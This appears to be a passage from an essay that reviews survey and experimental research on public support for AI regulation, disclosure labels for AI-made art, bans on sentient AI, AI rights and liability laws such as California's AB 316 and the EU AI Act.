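Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, and higher among people who considered AI risky and among those who knew more about it. Left-right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no significant difference. The last result conflicts with the American survey, but Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI requires regulation, a much weaker demand than slowing its development.

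They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. Participants chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They also preferred government control to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety was about the same whether the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The experiment didn't cover art, but since the preference held across such different areas, a new description of one painting program seems unlikely to change it.

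Opinions on regulation can also stay similar while feelings about AI change. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, those figures were 44% and 56%, yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) describes a Johns Hopkins survey of 2,122 American adults in which more than 73%, including many who viewed AI positively, wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices.

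In Europe, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that ideology affected support for legal requirements largely by shaping whether people thought existing EU rules were adequate. Publicity for an AI artist seldom explains these rules, so a news report that no law covers a particular harm may increase support for regulation more than any claim about a machine's creativity.

Hou and colleagues came close to testing whether human-like language changes these opinions. In their study, such wording barely changed participants' views on whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI or how far testing can prevent harm.

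Participants who read alarming articles became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The first change is more convincing, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading and had no comparison group for this part of the analysis. Some of the lost confidence may therefore come from the questions themselves. They did not ask about regulation, but their results suggest that an article about real dangers affects opinion more than one that only describes a system as thinking.

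### Who wants a label

Disclosure is the kind of oversight most likely to gain support when an AI seems independent. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people whether writers should disclose their use of AI in various hypothetical situations. Participants judging as readers considered disclosure more necessary than those judging as writers. Participants also saw more need for disclosure when the AI's contribution was harder to replace and when the final version contained more AI text.

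When the writer let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary, but writers thought it less necessary. Fang and colleagues had not expected this. If the same is true of music and pictures, people who leave most of the work to an AI will feel the least need to disclose it when their audience most wants to know. The Velvet Sundown's makers did not mention AI until outsiders had exposed the band.

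These stories changed what the AI did as well as how it was described, so they show how people respond to an independent AI, not to a promoter's exaggeration. But readers who believed the exaggeration would presumably want the same disclosure. Demand for labels varied little with whether the text was meant to entertain, teach or help someone evaluate the writer. This suggests that the demand extends to fiction, though the study did not cover visual art.

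Support for disclosure is high in surveys as well. Fang and colleagues cite one by the project Trusting News, in which 93.8% of more than 6,000 participants wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. In another survey, about advertising, 60% thought disclosure was necessary when AI generated descriptions and taglines. The first survey probably overstates general demand for disclosure, since people who answer a survey about trust in news are likely to care about it.

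Artists often want a different kind of disclosure, which would tell them whose work a company used to train its model. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed a survey of 252 practising American artists. Of these, 60 saw AI purely as a threat, 44 purely as a positive development, and 55 as both. The most common combination of views, held by 18 artists, was that AI is both threatening and useful, that its makers should disclose their training data, and that artists should own the results. These 18 would still donate their own work for training, so artists can want transparency without wanting AI art to disappear.

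Neither the label "made by an AI" nor "made by an artist using AI" gives these artists what they want. *Edmond de Belamy* is an unusual case, because Christie's reported what kind of portraits Obvious had used, but the painters were long dead and could not object.

Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein also compared the artists' answers with 125 articles, podcasts, legal filings and other documents about AI art from 2013 to 2025. They used software to sort the documents into 20 topics, and nearly all the artists' statements fell into two. The software put dozens of distinct positions on ownership and usefulness into a topic mainly about whether AI art is authentic. This suggests another way creator publicity could weaken oversight. Arguing about whether a machine is an artist may draw attention away from training data and payment, even if nobody's views on those issues change.

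The comparison doesn't establish that this happens. The artists answered questions about only five concerns, and the researchers used fixed templates to turn those answers into short statements, so the statements were bound to cluster to some extent. The researchers also didn't test whether promoters' claims affected the coverage.

### Bans and rights

Survey answers about bans depend on whom researchers ask and how. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to two samples of Americans in late 2024. In the nationally representative sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. Among people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, 57% did. They also saw less risk in AI, and measured demographic differences did not reliably explain the gap.

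The experiments with Corion all used Prolific. Random assignment keeps the comparison between descriptions fair, but the general public might respond more strongly than Prolific participants, who already use AI often and find it less threatening.

People were more tolerant when asked about a particular project than about a ban. Dreksler and colleagues asked people about a hypothetical state-of-the-art AI project that they believed had subjective experience. Of the 250 members of the American public who received no information about safeguards, 41.6% supported the project and 34% opposed it. Agreeing with a ban in principle is easier than opposing a particular project, which people may imagine as useful. Public support for bans is therefore real but not firm, and a promoter who shows people an appealing AI artist could weaken it more easily than one would expect from the 66% figure.

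Support for AI rights is lower. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand generally found that only a minority favoured any legal rights for robots. Verasight's September 2025 poll, *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*, covered 353 people who had used AI for mental-health or emotional support. Of these, 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8% thought they should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, 34% wanted no rights for AIs and 20% were unsure. This group probably feels more warmly towards AI than most people, so support for AI rights is likely to be lower among the general public.

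People are also willing to be polite to AI without protecting it. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate the acceptability of a selection of 100 uses and treatments of AI. Participants rated thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable, but they also accepted shutting down a system that claimed to be conscious and asked to continue existing. Describing an AI as independent made people slightly more considerate towards AI in the Corion experiments, but it would take a much larger change to make them object to switching one off.

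### Keeping a person answerable

Eriksson and colleagues' study is also relevant to liability. Participants ticked whether each use of AI was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. Together these five judgments predicted very accurately which uses people would accept. Someone who presents an AI as solely responsible for a work may therefore provoke resentment instead of escaping blame, if the audience sees this as a way to avoid responsibility. This is an inference, because participants judged uses of AI, not descriptions of it.

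Some legislatures have already ruled out that defence. A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or argue that someone else shares the fault. A narrower Utah rule, passed in 2024, prevents companies accused of breaking consumer-protection law from defending themselves by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. Under laws like these, advertising an AI as an independent artist gives a gallery no legal defence.

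Other laws deny AI the legal status it would need to take the blame itself. Idaho barred personhood for AI in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Accountability does not require that declaration, because a legislature can keep people liable without deciding whether a machine feels anything. These measures also do not restrict calling an AI an artist, because describing it that way in an auction catalogue does not make it a legal person.

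Disclosure rules bear more directly on the promoters' claims. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide generative systems to mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated, and to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, meaning a realistic imitation of real people, places or events, must disclose that it is artificial. For an obviously artistic or fictional work, a notice that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment is enough. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties.

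In June 2025, the music platform Deezer began tagging albums that contain AI-generated tracks. That September, Spotify announced support for a credit system that lets artists and record labels say whether they used AI for the vocals, instruments or production. Spotify's credits are more informative but depend on voluntary disclosure, which Fang and colleagues' results suggest will be least reliable when the AI did most of the work.

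The EU's rules and the platforms' labels don't specify how a promoter should describe an AI. Sotheby's could call Ai-Da an artist, and Xania Monet's profile could describe the singer as an AI figure, without breaking a rule that only requires them to disclose that AI was involved. A rule aimed at autonomous-creator framing would have to require promoters to name the people who chose, edited and published the work. It would have to apply even when the promoter has disclosed the use of AI, because a listener who knows that a singer is artificial may still not know who writes the songs.
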